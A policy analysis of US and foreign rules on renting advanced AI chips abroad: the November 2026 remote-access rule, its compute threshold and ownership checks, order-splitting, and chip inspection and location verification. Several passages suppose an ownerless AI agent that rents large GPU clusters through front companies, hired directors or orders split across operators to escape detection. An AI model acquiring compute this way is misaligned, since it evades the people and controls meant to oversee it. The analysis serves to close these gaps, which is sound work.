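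Under the proposal, a provider would have to collect a foreign customer's name, address, e-mail address, telephone number, means and source of payment, and the IP addresses used to access the account. If the customer was a company, the provider would also need the names of its beneficial owners, under the same definition that Egan and Heim used. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to run similar checks. The requirements would apply to rentals of any size, from a foreign student renting one server to a company renting thousands.

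A second part of the proposal, based on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, would have required providers to report foreign customers who were training large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the basis for this part. The department doesn't appear to have issued a final version of the identity checks either, so providers aren't required to carry them out.

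Even a final rule would have missed some front companies, because it did not cover American customers with only American owners. The 2021 order counts anyone located in the United States and any company formed there as American. Hao Global, the Texas company that bought GPUs for customers in China, would therefore have counted as an American customer with an American owner. The rule would also have missed an ownerless agent with a Texas company and a director in Houston.

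### Congress and the January 2026 licence conditions

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government control cloud access to advanced chips as it controls exports of the chips themselves. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bill had not become law by 18 November. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The act would mainly give the Commerce Department this power, and any duty to identify customers would have to come from rules the department made under the act.

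The same month, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security set conditions for licences to export certain AI chips, such as the H200, to China (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). A product's total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States.

The Federal Register text also requires the company receiving the chips to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. This explicit duty to check remote users applies only to recipients under these licences, and its main purpose is to keep out parties that American export rules already restrict.

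### How the November 2026 rule works

For years the bureau held that renting out computing power was not an export. It said so in a 2009 advisory opinion and again in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The provider keeps the chip and sends the customer no controlled goods, software or technology. So Chinese companies that couldn't legally buy the best chips could apparently rent them in Malaysia or Singapore.

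A new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts such rentals. It took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which means that it applies while the public can still comment, until 19 January 2027. Unusually, the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

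The rule regulates rentals of computing power by controlling the supply of chips to data centres. Anyone who exports an advanced chip, or passes it on abroad, needs a licence if they know it is going to a data centre that gives companies from listed countries access to a large amount of computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power in American export rules, summed across all the chips involved.

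The listed countries are the 22 in "Country Group D:5", which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the rule adds Macau. A company counts as coming from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. "Knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable.

The duty continues after delivery. A data centre in Malaysia might legally import GPUs for local customers and later rent them to a Chinese company above the threshold. The bureau treats this change of use as a new transfer, so the operator needs a licence even though no GPU has moved, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains. Suppliers must also warn recipients about this when they deliver the chips, according to the law firm Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant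 Computing Power* (2026).

The rule also covers a customer from an unlisted country if the customer trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in such training or supplies the company with models. A data centre may therefore need to know who its customers' customers are, information that tends to get lost when a reseller sublets GPUs. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not give operators the right to ask for it.

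Under a note to the rule, examined in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a chip supplier has to obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers and be able to show it to the bureau. Those checks have to cover whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. If the data centre won't or can't answer, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

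That presumption is probably the part of the rule that matters most for hidden buyers. Without it, suppliers who asked few questions could more easily claim they had no reason to be suspicious. Now a missing answer counts against the supplier, who must get one, apply for a licence or give up the sale.

The rule exempts computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests products in an online shop, if the supplier reports the arrangement. The exemption doesn't cover systems that generate text, so it doesn't apply to pretraining a language model.

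### Five countries and a 90-day deadline

Another part of the rule requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. The bureau considers the risk of diversion there unacceptably high. The 27 servers that Earthmade Computer sent to Kuala Lumpur needed no American licence at the time, but they would need one today unless the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in the United States.

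Suppliers who rely on that exception must file monthly reports. According to another article in the National Law Review (2026), these include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, and the quantity and TPP of the chips. The reports should make it easier to notice a small company that suddenly receives hundreds of servers. But they describe who receives hardware, so a remote tenant may never appear in them.

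Data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from listed countries have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Applying by then isn't enough. The rule doesn't define "significant volume", but the law firm A&O Shearman says in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) that it is reasonable to expect anything over 12 million TPP to count.

Data-centre landlords may be starting to check their tenants more closely. Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* reports that DayOne, a Singapore data-centre company, is ending its contracts with a unit of Megaspeed that rented 18 megawatts in Malaysia. That is enough power for five or six clusters of 2,048 H100s. The United States had just put Megaspeed and its units on the Entity List, which restricts their access to AI chips. The listing was probably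 DayOne's main reason, so the case is weak evidence of how the rule affects unlisted tenants.

Another landlord, Bridge Data Centres, removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian buildings in February, long before the rule, because of the American investigation. Banks that had lent to the Malaysian site then added to the pressure by tightening the wording of their loan documents.

The rule could still fail in court. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether existing law allows all of the rule. The bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to control remote access, and then issued the rule without them.

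The bureau also claims that a 2023 control already covered rentals in which a company from a listed country used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It says companies that broke this requirement should report themselves. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about these past rentals "significant but contestable".

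### The threshold in GPUs

A chip's TPP is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 can perform about 495 trillion of these steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 (2 × 495 × 16). By the National Law Review article's calculation, which uses the more exact figure of 15,832, it takes 758 H100s, or 95 servers, to exceed the threshold. It takes 334 of the newer B200s, which are listed in the article at about 36,000 TPP each.

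A cluster of 2,048 H100s has about 32.4 million TPP, or 2.7 times the threshold. The table compares this with other clusters and rentals, assuming that a company from a listed country uses all of each one.

| Hardware | Total TPP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 32 H100s (Nebius' limit without approval) | 0.5 million | 4% |
| 104 H100s (one of about twenty sites in a scattered DeepSeek-V3 run) | 1.6 million | 14% |
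| 160 B200s (the minimum at Covenant-72B's twenty sites) | 5.8 million | 48% |
| 512 H100s (Amazon's largest single Capacity Block) | 8.1 million | 68% |
| 1,024 H100s (Olmo 3.1 32B) | 16.2 million | 135% |
| 2,048 H100s | 32.4 million | 270% |

The threshold is low compared with earlier rules. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025 but nobody enforced, would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The new rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule.

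However, the threshold measures how much computing power a customer can use at once, without limiting how long they can use it. Based on the reported number of GPU-hours, 757 H100s would complete a run like DeepSeek-V3's in about five months, so the November rule would slow a Chinese customer down without preventing a run of this size. Egan and Heim's proposed threshold counted total computation, so a long rental of a small cluster would eventually have reached it.

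### An ownerless customer under the rule

The November rule concerns ties to listed countries, and a customer without such ties can still have no accountable human behind it. Suppose a company in Lisbon, wholly owned by its Portuguese director, rents 2,048 GPUs in Malaysia for an ownerless agent. The data centre checks for owners or controllers in listed countries and correctly finds none. It can then rent out the GPUs, and its chip supplier can keep delivering, without either of them violating the rule.

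The agent's actual control over the company probably wouldn't change this. The rule concerns control by "persons" in the listed countries, and the law doesn't treat an AI system as a person. Running on a server in Shanghai wouldn't obviously make an agent a person located in China. A prosecutor could argue otherwise, but probably only after somebody had discovered the agent.

A company with no owner would have more trouble. The data centre would ask who owned and controlled it and get no name. The data centre then couldn't show that nobody in a listed country controlled the company, and its chip supplier would face the presumption of knowledge. The supplier couldn't dismiss the customer as too small, because 2,048 H100s alone exceed the threshold. An ownership check would therefore expose the missing owner as a side effect, if the people running it insisted on a name.

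It is uncertain how much evidence sellers will demand, because the rule refers to "sufficient information". A strict compliance officer might require company records and identity documents, while a lenient one might accept a signed statement. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reads the note as requiring sellers to consider control as well as ownership. That should help sellers detect a director who owns the company but only passes on instructions, if they also ask about the project and the money, as Egan and Heim proposed.

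Suppliers also have the most leverage over data centres that want more chips. An operator that already has all the GPUs it needs is still liable for renting them to a forbidden customer, but suppliers can't withhold a shipment to make it share its customer records. Most operators in a growing market want more chips, so this gap may be small for now.

The larger gap is that the November rule doesn't cover GPUs in American data centres, because, according to the National Law Review article, they haven't been exported. The company from Lisbon would face no ownership check under the rule if it rented the same cluster in Texas. American policy has concentrated on keeping chips and their use away from China, but an ownerless agent could train the same models on a cluster in Texas as on one in Malaysia.

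### Europe, Malaysia and Singapore

No European Union law seems to require cloud companies to verify who is behind a large GPU rental. The EU's AI Act puts its duties on model developers, who must notify the European Commission if a model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, but DeepSeek-V3 took about a third of that. An ownerless agent would be unlikely to notify anyone anyway, and the company that rented it the GPUs has no duty to report the training run.

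Malaysia has focused on the hardware. Since July 2025 it has required permits for exporting American AI chips or moving them through the country. In November 2026 its trade minister said that data centres would also have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This is a small news site's summary of a plan, so the details may change. Power figures could help officials notice an undeclared cluster, since 2,048 H100s need around 3 megawatts, but they wouldn't show who was using a declared one.

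In Singapore, the known cases concern false declarations in server purchases, which general fraud law can cover. A customer that lies to a cloud company about its owner might commit the same offence. But fraud law doesn't require sellers to ask who owns a customer, and if they don't ask, the customer can hide its owner without lying.

### Orders split among several sellers

Any threshold gives customers a reason to stay below it. The November rule addresses this by counting "linked data centres" together. These are sites that share work and data over a network and operate as a single pool, even if they are far apart.

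This works best when one company runs all the sites and can add up its own rentals. The outcome is less clear when a customer rents from twenty unrelated operators and connects the sites with its own software. Training methods like DiLoCo share work and copies of a model between sites, so a court might consider the sites linked, but each operator would see a customer at 14 percent of the threshold. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that it is unclear under the rule whether operators must combine the capacity they rent to separate restricted customers.

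One way researchers have considered to detect a training run split among sellers is to compare the sellers' records. Several accounts may share an owner or source of money, or they may start at about the same time, run at full power for weeks and exchange data at regular intervals. Each clue is weak alone, because ordinary companies also rent from several clouds and copy large files between them.

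This approach assumes that sellers keep comparable records and may share them, perhaps through a government office so that competitors don't see each other's customers. It also assumes that investigators can handle the false alarms. In a hypothetical case, if 10,000 ordinary customers rented these mid-sized clusters and a test wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, it would produce 100 false alarms. Even if the test also caught all twenty accounts in one real scheme, five out of six flagged accounts would belong to innocent customers. An alarm could therefore justify more questions, but it shouldn't automatically end a rental.

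The other approach relies on the chips. Yonadav Shavit, an AI policy researcher, proposed in 2023 that training chips occasionally save a record of the model weights in their memory. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips and compare the records with the training runs that developers had declared. If an undeclared run uses a share f of all chips, and the inspectors examine n of them, the chance that they miss every chip in the run is

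(1 − f)^n

Inspectors would need to examine about 145 chips in a fleet of 100,000 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of 2,048 used in a run. If those 2,048 were scattered among five million chips around the world, inspectors would need to examine about 7,300 for the same chance. The number of sellers doesn't affect either figure, so splitting an order among several wouldn't help the customer avoid detection.

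However, this method works only if somebody knows where nearly all the chips are and the owners let inspectors in. The chips must also keep records that their users can't falsify, and inspectors must be able to recognize a stored fragment as part of a model in training. Most chips already in use weren't built for this. Inspections would also have to be frequent to catch a two-month training run in time to stop it.

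### Objections to mandatory checks

Customers have good reason to dislike handing over passports, home addresses and payment details, because thieves could steal the records, especially from neoclouds with the security flaws that SemiAnalysis found. A high threshold removes much of this objection, since hardly any private person rents a thousand GPUs. The objection applied much more strongly to the 2024 proposal, which had no threshold. But to detect split orders, sellers must record and share information about smaller customers too, which reduces those customers' privacy somewhat.

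Even a $50,000 investigation of one customer would add less than 1 percent to the $7.7 million bill for a pretraining run like DeepSeek-V3's. Operators also have to calculate TPP across their sites, renegotiate contracts and keep records, which is likely to cost more than the checks themselves. Those costs are harder for a small neocloud to absorb than for Amazon. They could push small firms to sell through resellers, which would make it harder to see who was using the GPUs.

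Some business might also move to countries with looser rules, as Wijk expected when he discussed rogue agents. The November rule is fairly resistant to this because it applies to American chips in any country. The bureau also warns that it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion. The rule would be harder to apply to data centres full of Chinese chips.

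A law that covered only data centres in the United States would be easier to avoid than a broader one, because buyers could rent elsewhere. But the stricter checks currently apply abroad, so an American identity requirement would partly close a gap that favours renting in the United States.

AI has made false documents easier to produce, and a seller that only looks at an uploaded passport may learn very little. Checking the details against an official register is better, but the registers have gaps. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their beneficial owners to the federal government. GPU sellers couldn't search the federal ownership register anyway, so they would have to rely on state company records, which often don't name the owners, or on the customer's bank.

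Genuine documents are probably a bigger problem than forged ones, since the front companies in the smuggling cases had real owners and an agent could hire a real director. But an identity check puts a real name on the order, and the risk of prosecution might deter some people from signing. That risk can't deter the agent itself, but if the agent needs a signature, it has to find a person willing to take the risk.

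### Chips that report their location

Chips could also help to enforce export controls by proving roughly where they are. In the usual proposal, each chip holds a secret key. A trusted server sends it a random message, the chip signs the message with its key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the distance in kilometres is at most

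d = 200 × t / 2

where t is the time for the round trip in milliseconds. If a reply reaches a server in Singapore after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. Someone can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster to make it seem closer. This assumes that nobody can copy the key out of the chip and use it elsewhere.

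The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. This might have exposed the alleged Super Micro scheme much earlier, because a replica server can't sign a message. It would also have helped track the servers that Earthmade sent to Malaysia and, allegedly, on to China. An owner could keep the chips offline, but regular checks would show that they had stopped replying.

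Location reports would be much less useful against a hidden tenant, because they would be accurate without showing who was logged in. If an agent's front company bought its own servers, the reports could lead police to the building, but only after someone had noticed a problem with the buyer.
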